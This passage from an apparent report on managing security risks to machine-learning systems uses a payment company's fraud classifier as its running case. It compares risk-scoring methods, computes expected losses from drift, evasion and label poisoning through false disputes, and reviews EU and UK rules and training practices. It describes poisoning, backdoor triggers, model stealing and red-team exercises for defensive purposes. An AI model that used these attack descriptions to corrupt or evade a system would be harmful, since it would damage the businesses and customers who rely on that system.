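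Muhammad and colleagues want the formula for U to emphasise the most serious combinations, but it does the opposite, bringing the scores of large risks closer together. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The likelihood rating is the main problem for the payment company. The 31 poisoning incidents and 13 drift incidents are published cases, and a company has little reason to publicise a model that has merely gone stale. The counts for the 29 groups add up to only 624, although the paper describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents.

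Muhammad and colleagues simulate uncertainty by varying each likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the other ratings slightly. For poisoning, 90% of the simulated scores are at or below 0.771, which makes the result look very stable, but the simulation leaves out larger errors that could change the ranking. If the likelihood of poisoning were 1 instead of 4, its score would be 0.595, below that of drift. An error of that size is quite possible when most attacks go unreported.

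The paper acknowledges that incident databases are affected by underreporting and by regional and industry biases, and that impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. It reports no test of whether groups with higher scores later cause more or costlier incidents.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Events per year, loss per event | Euros per year | A company can check drift estimates against its accounts, but seldom attack estimates |
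| Severity × occurrence × detection | Three ratings | A score from 1 to 1,000 | Long use in engineering, but occurrence is ambiguous for attacks |
| Attacker's cost and gain | Prices, gain, chance of success | Whether an attack pays | A company can check prices but not motives |
| Exposure and severity (Grosse and Alahi) | Published research on attacks | Qualitative ratings | The ratings rest on research papers, not counts of real attacks |
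| Breier and colleagues | Safeguards, asset values, implementation scores | Protection scores, coverage of assets, cost efficiency | One small invented example |
| CORTEX | Incident counts, judged impact, five further ratings | A score from 0 to 1 | Simulations with small changes to the inputs |

Expected loss is the only one of these methods that produces a figure the company can compare with the price of a safeguard. It also requires the company to estimate how often attacks will happen. The other methods can help with this, since the company can raise or lower its estimate based on the attacker's costs and its own exposure.

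### Three risks in euros

To complete the comparison, the company needs an estimate for poisoning through false disputes. Breier and colleagues distinguish the immediate impact of an attack from its longer-term cost. A campaign against many shops might immediately cost 150,000 euros for cleaning the labels, retraining the model and refunding fees. Compensation claims and the departure of angry shops might cost another 750,000 euros over the following years, for a total of 900,000 euros.

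The rate is much less certain. The fraud team estimates that there would be 0.1 to 0.4 attempts at such a campaign a year, and that 20 to 50% of them would succeed. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 successful campaigns a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.2.

| Risk | Events per year | Loss per event (euros) | Expected loss per year (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
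| Evasion campaign | 0.3 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Poisoning, low estimate | 0.02 | 900,000 | 18,000 |
| Poisoning, high estimate | 0.2 | 900,000 | 180,000 |

Poisoning is the smallest of the three risks at the low estimate and the largest at the high one. It overtakes evasion at 60,000 / 900,000 ≈ 0.07 campaigns a year and drift at 80,000 / 900,000 ≈ 0.09. The ranking therefore depends on how often poisoning campaigns occur, which is the figure the company knows least about, and more precise figures for drift would barely help settle it.

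Replacing the range with a single best estimate would hide this. The midpoint of 0.02 and 0.2 is 0.11, which gives 99,000 euros and puts poisoning first. But someone who thinks in multiples might choose 0.063, about three times the low estimate and a third of the high one, which gives 57,000 euros and puts poisoning last. Strictly, expected loss uses the average of all the rates the company considers possible, and this average depends heavily on how much weight the company gives the high ones.

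The decision about a safeguard is a little easier than the ranking. Suppose a control costs 50,000 euros a year and removes 80% of the loss from poisoning. It pays for itself if the number of campaigns per year exceeds

50,000 / (0.8 × 900,000) ≈ 0.07

At 0.08 campaigns a year, poisoning costs less than drift, but the control against it is still worth buying. Drift could be the largest risk and have no affordable remedy. Always spending on the largest risk can therefore waste money.

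### Reporting a range

An entry in the company's risk assessment should give both ends of the range and the points at which the conclusion changes. It might read, "We estimate that poisoning through false disputes would cost 18,000 to 180,000 euros a year. It would cost more than drift if we expect more than one successful campaign every 11 years or so. The proposed control pays for itself if we expect more than one every 14 years or so." The entry should also give the reasons for the estimates.

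Managers who know nothing about machine learning can still discuss an entry like this. They can consider whether one campaign in 14 years seems likely for a company with so many shops and account holders, even if they have no opinion on whether the rate is 0.063 or 0.11.

The entry also shows what to investigate next. The company cannot easily find out how many people will attempt a campaign, but its engineers can retrain the model with invented disputes to test what share of attempts would succeed. If about 20% succeed, the range shrinks to 0.02 to 0.08 successful campaigns a year, or 18,000 to 72,000 euros, and poisoning stays below drift. If about 50% succeed, the range is 0.05 to 0.2, and the control saves more than it costs over most of that range.

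The other two risks need ranges as well. If evasion campaigns happen between 0.2 and 0.5 times a year, they would cost 40,000 to 100,000 euros a year, so evasion could also rank first. When several ranges overlap, the company cannot rank the risks reliably and should compare safeguards by their break-even points instead.

### What expected loss leaves out

A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same expected loss. An attack that costs 900,000 euros once in ten years and one that costs 9 million once in a hundred years both have an expected loss of 90,000 euros a year. A company with reserves of 5 million would survive the first but not the second. With a 1% chance each year, the larger attack has nearly a 10% chance of happening within ten years (1 − 0.99^10). The company should therefore report the largest plausible loss next to the average, and may want insurance even if the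 premium exceeds the expected loss.

The average also does not match the loss in any actual year. At 0.09 poisoning campaigns a year, the company would lose nothing to poisoning in about nine years out of ten and 900,000 euros or more in the tenth. After several years without a loss, a manager may conclude that the control was a waste of money, even though the estimate predicts no loss in most years.

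The calculation includes harm to people outside the company only if that harm costs the company money. Suppose false disputes lead the classifier to block a small shop's customers, and the shop loses 60,000 euros in sales and closes. If the payment company loses only 2,000 euros in fees, its expected loss counts only the 2,000. Honest cardholders whose payments fail at the till may not appear in it. A separate column for losses to others would keep these harms visible and stop the company from treating an attack as minor just because someone else bears the harm.

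Attackers can also move to the next weakest point. Suppose the control discourages 80% of poisoning campaigns, and half of the discouraged attackers turn to evasion instead. For each poisoning campaign a year expected without it, the control then saves the company 720,000 euros but adds 0.4 evasion campaigns, which cost 80,000 euros in total. The break-even point rises from about 0.07 to 50,000 / 640,000 ≈ 0.08 poisoning campaigns a year. The change is small because evasion costs much less than poisoning. If attackers moved to an equally harmful attack, half of the benefit would disappear.

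### Defences that affect other risks

A safeguard against one risk can raise or lower another even if attackers do not react. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring such side effects. In one experiment, they tested whether differential privacy, a defence against membership inference, also protects against backdoors. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can change the model and adds random noise during training.

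The team trained a language model with three billion parameters to classify sentences by sentiment, using 67,349 training records. They planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the records and giving these the label that the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the trigger then worked:

| Poisoned records | No defence | Strict privacy setting | Looser privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
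| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Differential privacy nearly eliminated the small attack but did almost nothing against the large one. It limits the influence of each record, but many records that push the model in the same direction can still change it. A team that tested only one attack size would have concluded either that the defence stops backdoors or that it is useless against them. The strict setting also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the looser one by up to 2.

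At the payment company, 30 false disputes a week would put 360 poisoned records into the twelve weeks of training data, all with the same purpose. The experiment used a different model and attack, so it does not show whether differential privacy would stop them. It does suggest why a cap on each shop's disputes might work better, since the cap limits the influence of the whole group of records.

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training, a defence against evasion, makes a model easier to steal. They measured the share of inputs on which a stolen copy agrees with the original. On census data, which is tabular like the payment company's, agreement rose from 95.3% to 98.3% as adversarial training became stronger. The team suggests that the defence may make theft easier because it produces more predictable models.

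Their other results give some reason to doubt that an undefended model would have been harder to steal. In a separate experiment on the same census data, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 99.1% of the time, more than copies of any of the defended models did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments started from models with somewhat different accuracy. On clothing images, by contrast, most of the defended models were easier to copy than the undefended ones.

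The separate experiment tested outlier removal, a defence against poisoning that discards suspicious training records. Removing 10% of the census records left the model about as easy to steal but lowered its accuracy from 84.6% to 81.8%, which raises failure risk. The same 2.8-point drop at the payment company would mean 28,000 more wrong decisions a week.

Waheed and colleagues conclude that the strength and direction of such effects vary greatly with the data, the model and the settings, so a team has to measure them on its own system. Their library cannot yet test several training defences together, as many companies would need to.

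The payment company can include side effects in its calculation. Suppose the 50,000-euro control makes the classifier slower to learn about real waves of fraud, which adds 10,000 euros to the cost of each drift episode. With two episodes a year, the control costs 70,000 euros in total, and the break-even point rises from 0.07 to about 0.10 poisoning campaigns a year. If the control instead saves 20,000 euros a year by filtering out honest customers' mistaken disputes, the break-even point falls to about 0.04. The engineers can find out which effect is larger by replaying a year of old payments with and without the control.

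## What laws and standards ask of the assessment

The payment company is largely free to decide how it compares drift with poisoning. But EU law will soon require providers of some other AI systems to assess and reduce certain risks, including poisoning. The main British, American and international documents on the subject are voluntary.

### Which fraud detectors count as high-risk

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists many of these by purpose. Credit scoring is listed because it determines access to loans, housing and electricity and may perpetuate discrimination, according to the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The entry excludes "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The payment company's classifier doesn't assess creditworthiness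 in the first place, so it is very probably not high-risk.

The European Commission published its interpretation of the list in May 2026, in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *High risk AI in financial services* on Mondaq, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. If the payment company also used its scores to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it could lose the exception. The firm adds that there is no such exception for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

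A very similar model can be high-risk in a public office. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that checks sickness benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. It is high-risk even though a person decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because a flag can delay or suspend benefits.

The Act therefore classifies systems by the harm they could do to people, not by their exposure to attackers. Raff and colleagues named financial institutions among the organisations that face constant attacks, yet the Act's security requirements do not cover a payment company's fraud classifier. EU rules on the computer security of financial firms still apply to the company.

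### Errors and attacks under the AI Act

If the payment company adapted its classifier for a welfare office, *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, would require it to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The company would have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It would also have to check data from live use for other risks, and take measures to address the risks it found. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit.

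The risks covered by Article 9 do not include the company's own losses. If poisoned labels made the system flag honest applicants, the assessment would have to count the harm to the applicants but not the company's lost income. The column for losses to others would therefore matter more for Article 9 than the company's own expected loss.

Article 9 doesn't mention attackers, but appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide, interprets it as covering malicious use outside the system's intended purpose. "Misuse" is an awkward word for poisoning, however, since someone who corrupts the labels may never use the system.

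*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, is more explicit. Its fourth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops from biased outputs. The fifth paragraph requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

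The fifth paragraph first addresses attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that also weakened STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity. Suppose people falsely report their neighbours through the welfare office's ordinary hotline, and the reports influence the labels. A narrow reader might not call these people unauthorised, because they are allowed to use the hotline. But the paragraph later names attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which describes an organised campaign of false reports well, so a provider would be wise to include such a campaign in the assessment.

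The two articles leave much of the method unspecified. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A miss rate below 2% would be such a threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether an attacker who can try 100 times will succeed. The company could add a second threshold, such as a limit on the share of simulated attackers who succeed within five attempts. It must also consider how the Act's requirements interact, for example when a more robust model is less accurate.

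In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its legal terms with machine learning research. Article 15 covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, but drift and poisoning can look alike, so a provider may not know which paragraph applies when performance drops. Investigating both possible causes is safer.

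### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

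Most systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A model retrained every week could change its behaviour many times while its design stays the same, so it might keep the exemption for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the welfare office's classifier, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also restates that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The provider still has to deal with errors and faults under the AI Act, so it could end up with two separate assessments. It should check that at least one of them covers problems such as corrupted labels.

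Article 55 sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. If the payment company rented such a model to read dispute forms, the duties would normally stay with the model's provider.

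One duty does apply to the payment company. Article 4 requires all providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. It does not specifically mention attacks, so a course on using chatbots responsibly might satisfy it without covering poisoning.

### The UK's assessment and code of practice

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study the UK government commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, lists 32 vulnerabilities from design to maintenance. It attributes 11 to AI alone, six to ordinary software and 15 to both. One of the 11 is "Inadequate Threat Modelling", which lets attackers exploit routes that nobody foresaw. The list also includes the use of unreliable sources to label data, which closely fits the fraud classifier, and drift, which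 attackers can exploit or cause.

The researchers did not rank the vulnerabilities, because they considered a ranking subjective and found no literature to base one on. A team can use the list to look for threats but not to set priorities. The researchers also interviewed five Grant Thornton clients in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know about the AI used in their operations or its risks, while others recognised the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. A sample of five clients from one firm is too small and narrow to establish how common either problem is, but larger interview studies found both.

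The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and contains 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It covers developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control data permissions and integrity), but not academics who build systems only for research.

The first principle, on awareness, requires an organisation's security training to include AI security and be "tailored to the specific roles and responsibilities of staff members". Developers must also receive training in preventing weaknesses in algorithms and models. These requirements are much more specific than the EU's duty on AI literacy.

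The second principle combines the two kinds of risk by requiring systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Anyone deciding whether to create an AI system must document its security risks along with the business requirements, so security would come up before the project brief is final.

The third principle requires organisations to analyse threats and manage security risks. It recommends that threat modelling address "AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". These examples omit evasion, which thieves are more likely to try against the fraud classifier than membership inference. A team that used the three examples as a checklist would miss one of its main threats.

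ETSI adopted the 13 principles in a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025. NCSC's slide deck *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the plan to turn the specification into a full European standard and align it with the AI Act. ETSI has since published that standard as EN 304 223. It is also voluntary, and following it would create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU listed it for that purpose in its Official Journal.

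### International and American guidance

The British code builds on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cyber security agency CISA published in November 2023 with support from agencies in other countries. Its section on secure design recommends that data scientists and developers stay aware of both security threats and failure modes, and that teams consider what would happen if an AI component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly. A team that follows this advice would look at false disputes and confusing shop names in the same session.

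NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, covers a wider range of risks. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists security as a quality of a trustworthy system, alongside safety, reliability, privacy and fairness. The framework mentions poisoning and adversarial examples and recommends risk management training for staff, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

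The attack taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for NIST in 2025 has a narrower purpose. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and discusses defences, but does not cover accidental failures. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cyber security framework to AI. The draft covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks that use AI.

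| Document | Binding? | Who is covered | Security and failure risks together? | Are attacks named? | Is training included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | One risk process, with separate paragraphs on faults and attacks | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | For deployers, where appropriate; Article 4 adds general AI literacy |
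| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks of any cause, plus a separate security duty | No, but it requires adversarial testing | No |
| UK assessment | No, it is a study | Nobody has duties under it | Failures appear mainly as openings for attackers | Yes, many | No |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Developers, operators, data custodians | Yes in design, but threat modelling concentrates on security | Poisoning, inversion, membership inference and others | Yes, by role |
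| 2023 guidelines | No | Providers of AI systems | Yes | Poisoning, prompt injection and others | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Yes | Poisoning, adversarial examples | Yes |
| NIST attack taxonomy | No | Anyone who needs a vocabulary | No, attacks only | Yes, in detail | No |

### What would change at the payment company

Every document in the table that gives detailed advice on attacks is voluntary for the payment company. If the company followed the British code, several of its earlier problems would be harder to overlook.

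The code requires developers to involve data custodians from their own organisation in discussions about what data a system needs. At the payment company, the model team would meet with the people who handle disputes, and somebody from customer service could explain how easy it is to file a dispute. The company would still have to choose a custodian for the labels, because nobody is currently responsible for them.

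Developers must also check and clean their data, and repeat this whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. For the fraud classifier, that means every Sunday, and a count of disputes per shop would be a sensible check. The code's advice on monitoring lists both data drift and data poisoning as possible causes of unexpected behaviour, so an analyst following it would have reason to consider both.

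The code allows operators to consider the cost of controls and their own tolerance for risk. The company could therefore reject an expensive robust model and still comply, provided it had analysed the threat.

### Awareness or paperwork

Rules could raise awareness, since the password experiments and the interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that people mostly do and learn what is asked of them. Requiring staff training to cover attacks on models would reach people who would not otherwise look into them. It would be less helpful to organisations that already know the risks but have nobody who can assess them.

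A company can also satisfy a rule with very little thought. Its record might read, "Data poisoning: considered. Access to the training table is restricted." An auditor who checks only whether the record mentions poisoning would accept this, although it omits the dispute form. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* warns that an organisation can comply fully with standards and still have poor security, and that fixating on compliance can make security worse, especially when both are paid for from the same budget. This is a law firm's opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible. If the payment company spent its 50,000 euros on documentation, it would have nothing left for a cap on disputes.

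Concern about paperwork has already influenced the law. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to support AI literacy and states that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones. This suggests that the old duty was burdensome, but it does not show whether people learned anything as a result of it.

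The figures on the British code mostly measure approval. In a consultation before its publication, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Respondents also repeatedly asked for more detail on how to apply the code, so the government produced the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy. Neither the approval nor the guide shows that development teams now find more threats. DSIT's breaches survey cannot show this either, because it does not compare businesses that follow the code with those that don't.

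The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how they work in practice. Researchers could record which threats providers find now, then do the same with those providers once the duties are in force. Providers of similar systems outside the Act's high-risk list, such as financial fraud detectors, could serve as a comparison group.

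## Practices that raise awareness of attacks

The British code requires training on AI security but largely leaves its form to organisations. They could use puzzles, courses, card games, collections of past incidents or routine tests. Researchers have evaluated a few of these practices, mostly with small groups. Some tested whether participants became more interested in attacks, and others whether they could name more risks. Interest or knowledge protects people only if it leads to a change in design, which does not always happen. An engineer at the payment company might enjoy a workshop on poisoning, explain the attack correctly a week later, and still not think of the dispute form when the team designs its next model.

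### Attack puzzles for students

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the player attacks a practice system and finds a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof of success. These challenges are meant to help people understand an attack better by having them carry it out. Kakkad and colleagues built two such challenges, both about a fictional bakery, for picoCTF, an educational website.

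In the beginner's challenge, the player types sentences about six kinds of product. The model retrains after every sentence, and the player wins by raising its confidence to 80% in all six categories. This challenge shows how user input changes a model but involves no attack. In the advanced challenge, the player has to poison the bakery's chatbot so that it misclassifies orders for one popular cookie. The player has access to the training data and knows how the system works.

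Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve solved the beginner's challenge, but none managed to poison the chatbot, which was the attack the study was supposed to teach. About half still said they had enough time, and the others suggested 30 minutes on average.

The students rated four statements about their attitudes before and after the challenges. Afterwards, more disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more agreed that such puzzles are a good way to learn about subjects like machine learning. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they became slightly less convinced that the puzzles are good for learning about security. The questionnaire also asked whether the challenges had improved their knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but the paper does not report the answers. Nobody tested the students'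 knowledge or asked them to find risks in a design.

The study had no control group, so half an hour of reading about a poisoned chatbot might have changed the students' attitudes just as much. The students were also an unusual audience, since Kakkad and colleagues had advertised for security or puzzle enthusiasts, 14 of the 15 had used such puzzles before, and only two named artificial intelligence as a specialty. The results therefore provide little evidence about data scientists who consider security someone else's job.

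The paper also reports a link between the students' field of study and how much they liked the puzzles. It gives a value of 0.006, but this is not a real p-value, and the team's survey of professionals has the same problem. The p-value calculated from the counts in the appendix is 0.07, which is above the usual threshold for significance.

A more useful result for teachers is that only one student said earlier puzzles had helped them learn about adversarial machine learning, compared with nine for attacks on websites and nine for cryptography. Kakkad and colleagues plan to add hints, intermediate levels and more realistic stories. In a version for the payment company, players could file invented disputes against a small shop, retrain the classifier, and watch it block the shop's honest customers. This version would require no mathematics, and most players could probably finish it.

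### Courses and card games

A compulsory course within a machine learning degree would also reach students who have no interest in security. They could train a model, attack it, add a defence, and measure how much the defence reduces accuracy. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) names the lack of such teaching at universities as a significant reason why practitioners struggle to evaluate the security of their own systems.

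The survey by Grosse and colleagues could not show whether such courses raise concern about attacks or attract people who are already concerned. A university could learn more by randomly assigning half of its students to take the course in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and asking all of them to examine the same system design in between.

Threat-modelling card games are for teams that already have a system to discuss. The best known is Microsoft's Elevation of Privilege, and Elevation of MLsec applies the idea to machine learning. Each card describes a threat, and the player who puts it down explains how that threat could affect the system in the team's diagram. If the explanation is convincing, the team records the threat and the player scores a point.

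A card game about security threats brings up attacks that the players would not have remembered, and everyone gets a turn, including customer service staff. Unlike a puzzle about a made-up business, the game also produces a list of threats to a real design. However, a far-fetched threat can score as many points as a likely one, so the team still has to estimate likelihood and impact afterwards.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from playing the game. A fair test would be to give some teams the game and others the same threats as a printed list. Even if both groups found the same number of threats, the game might be worthwhile if it persuaded more people to come to the meeting.

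### Learning from past incidents

An incident at a similar company can make a risk seem more real than a general description does. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a product's description with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and normally shows the five most relevant. A language model describes how similar incidents could happen to the product and suggests safeguards. For an e-mail marketing service, the tool found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages. For a digital wallet, it found one in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations.

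Twenty-one graduate students and researchers tried the tool in sessions of up to two hours. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then used the tool and revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. One participant began with technical risks and added ethics, governance and bias. Another turned a list of risks into a procedure with scenarios, a ranking and planned safeguards. A third said their first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents had provided reasons for it.

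The participants also rated their own plans on 11 scales, including completeness, rigour and confidence, and the ratings rose on every scale. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tool may not have caused it. People who spend up to two hours on a product usually have more to say about it at the end, and the participants knew which plan was the improved one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and no independent ratings of the plans.

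They did not count security risks separately either, so a participant who added five accidental failures and no attacks would have looked like a success. The final version of the tool compares products and incidents on 21 features. None of these features is specifically about whether the harm was intentional, although the one for the failure mechanism may partly cover this.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) presents a tool that drafts risk reports to improve model cards, the short documents that describe a model to potential users. The tool collects risks from the cards of similar models and from 649 recorded incidents, links them to possible uses of the model, and suggests safeguards.

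In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose one model for describing news photographs and another for subtitling speech, each from two candidates of similar quality. After a first choice, they read about a past incident, read a risk report, then chose again and explained their decision. In one task the report came from RiskRAG, and in the other it consisted of the risk sections of the original model cards. Three of the researchers counted the risks and safeguards in each explanation and rated its quality.

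With RiskRAG, the developers named significantly more risks and safeguards and gave better explanations. The designers named more risks and explained their choices better. The differences for the media professionals were not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than self-ratings, because it includes a comparison and someone other than the participants did the scoring. But the scorers had helped to develop the tool, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which report each participant had read. Participants could also copy risks straight from the report, so the count does not show how many they would find without a report in their next project.

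The study again did not measure security separately. Both incidents were accidental failures. An image model had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", and a speech model had invented violent language during pauses. A developer could get a high score by discussing bias and invented text without thinking of an attacker. Everyone read about an incident whichever report they received, so the study also can't isolate the effect of learning from a past case.

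Here the researchers came close to measuring changes in design, because choosing a different model is a design decision. About 82% of the developers changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG report and 76% after reading the ordinary one, a difference of about two people. The candidate models were of similar quality, so a change was not necessarily an improvement.

The developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading the reports. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues link to more cautious thinking, but the difference between the two reports was not statistically significant.

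### Security questions in documentation

A compulsory field in a form reaches everyone who fills it in, including people who would not open an incident tool. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards. It would cover what might attract attackers, who can access the model, where the training and test data came from, how the developers have protected the model, what limits make it harder to steal, and the results of security tests.

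Appel also proposes four questions for datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets. Does the purpose of the data make an attack more likely? Did the developers take measures against attacks when they processed the data? Have any attacks on the data succeeded? Will there be security updates?

Students stored passwords more securely when researchers asked them to, and engineers might similarly think about attacks if a form requires it. At the payment company, the form's field on data sources would lead engineers to the disputes, and its question about earlier attacks would give them a reason to call customer service.

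Developers asked to document risks could write "none known" without investigating. Rao and colleagues examined about 461,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of the section in another card. Developers could copy a sentence such as "We have cleaned the training data" in the same way.

Appel acknowledges that many practitioners will leave the documentation incomplete and some will not have the information they need. Published details could also help attackers. For instance, a thief who reads that a company blocks a card after five refusals will stop after four. The company could avoid this by publishing a short version of the documentation and keeping the full one internal.

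The proposal is untested, but Appel suggests a good way to test it. An organisation would make the new fields compulsory for some of its employees, attack the systems documented with and without the fields, and compare how often the attacks succeed. This would measure changes in the systems themselves. The organisation would have to choose the employees at random, because volunteers might have built safer systems anyway.

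### Attack tests, red teams and specialists in model teams

A development pipeline is the set of automatic steps that turn new code or data into a running system. The payment company could add an attack test to its pipeline that runs every Sunday. The test would train a second model with 30 invented disputes against a small shop, then compare how many of the shop's honest customers the new model and the second model block. If the difference exceeded a set limit, the new model would not go live until an engineer had investigated.

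Such a test can improve a design even if only the person who writes it has heard of poisoning. Its result describes how the model behaves, which is more informative than what engineers say about security. Appel recommends that the documentation link to open-source tools for these tests, such as Microsoft's Counterfit.

Engineers might start to dismiss the alarms if too many are false. If one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the company can expect two or three a year, and ten such tests would produce about 26. A fixed test also covers only the attack its author thought of. A classifier that withstands 30 disputes against one shop may still be vulnerable to a cardholder who waits until the seventh week to dispute a fraudulent payment.

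A red team can look for attacks that nobody has written a test for. Some professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues recommended hiring attackers, or "purple teaming", in which the attackers work with the defenders. At the payment company, a red team with 30 accounts could work on a copy of the system and file disputes against a test shop through the ordinary form. If the retrained model then blocked the shop's customers, it would be hard to argue that outsiders cannot reach the training data.

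According to Kakkad and colleagues, a paper by Feffer and others found that current red-team exercises for generative AI serve as a regulatory check and do not provide a concrete security solution. The number of weaknesses a red team finds is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the team's skill and time as well as on the system. If the designers only receive a report at the end, they may repair the weaknesses it lists without learning to avoid similar ones. Purple teaming should help, since the designers can watch how an attacker thinks.

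A company could also permanently assign a security specialist to the model team. While the engineers are still deciding how to turn disputes into labels, the specialist could ask who files them. The team would also know whose job it is to propose a cap on disputes.

The effect of such specialists is easy to misjudge. A company will probably assign them to its most exposed systems, and they will notice attacks that others overlook, so their teams may record more incidents than the rest even if the specialists prevent a lot of harm. Their colleagues may also stop thinking about attacks because the specialists do it for them. To check for this, the company could ask a team to review a design while its specialist is away.

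### Weighing the evidence

| Practice | Who took part | What the researchers measured | Did they count security and failure risks separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack puzzles (Kakkad and colleagues) | 15 students | Attitudes, and whether they solved the puzzles | No, they did not count risks |
| Courses on attacks (Grosse and colleagues) | 139 practitioners, 40 of whom had taken a course | How relevant each attack seemed | No, they asked only about attacks |
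| Past incidents (Tang and colleagues) | 21 students and researchers | Diagrams, interviews and self-ratings | No |
| Risk reports (Rao and colleagues) | 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Risks and safeguards named, quality of explanations, choice of model | No |
| Security fields in documentation (Appel) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Not applicable |

None of these studies shows that a practice leads teams to find more security risks in a new design, or that it improves designs. The RiskRAG study comes closest, and it is the only one in the table that compared its intervention with an alternative.

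Before-and-after studies without a control group can greatly overstate the effect of training. Suppose people name five risks before a training session and eight after it. If a second group spends the same time with a blank sheet of paper and goes from five to seven, the training accounts for only one of the three additional risks.

Small samples also make the results imprecise. If about half of 15 students agree with a statement, the true share among similar students could be from about 25% to 75%. The developers of the puzzles, RiskLens and RiskRAG tested their own work, and may have unintentionally made choices that favoured it.

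Nobody checked whether the effects in the three experiments lasted. A team at the payment company may design a new model only once a year, so a workshop in January might have to influence a decision in November.

### When attention to attacks does harm

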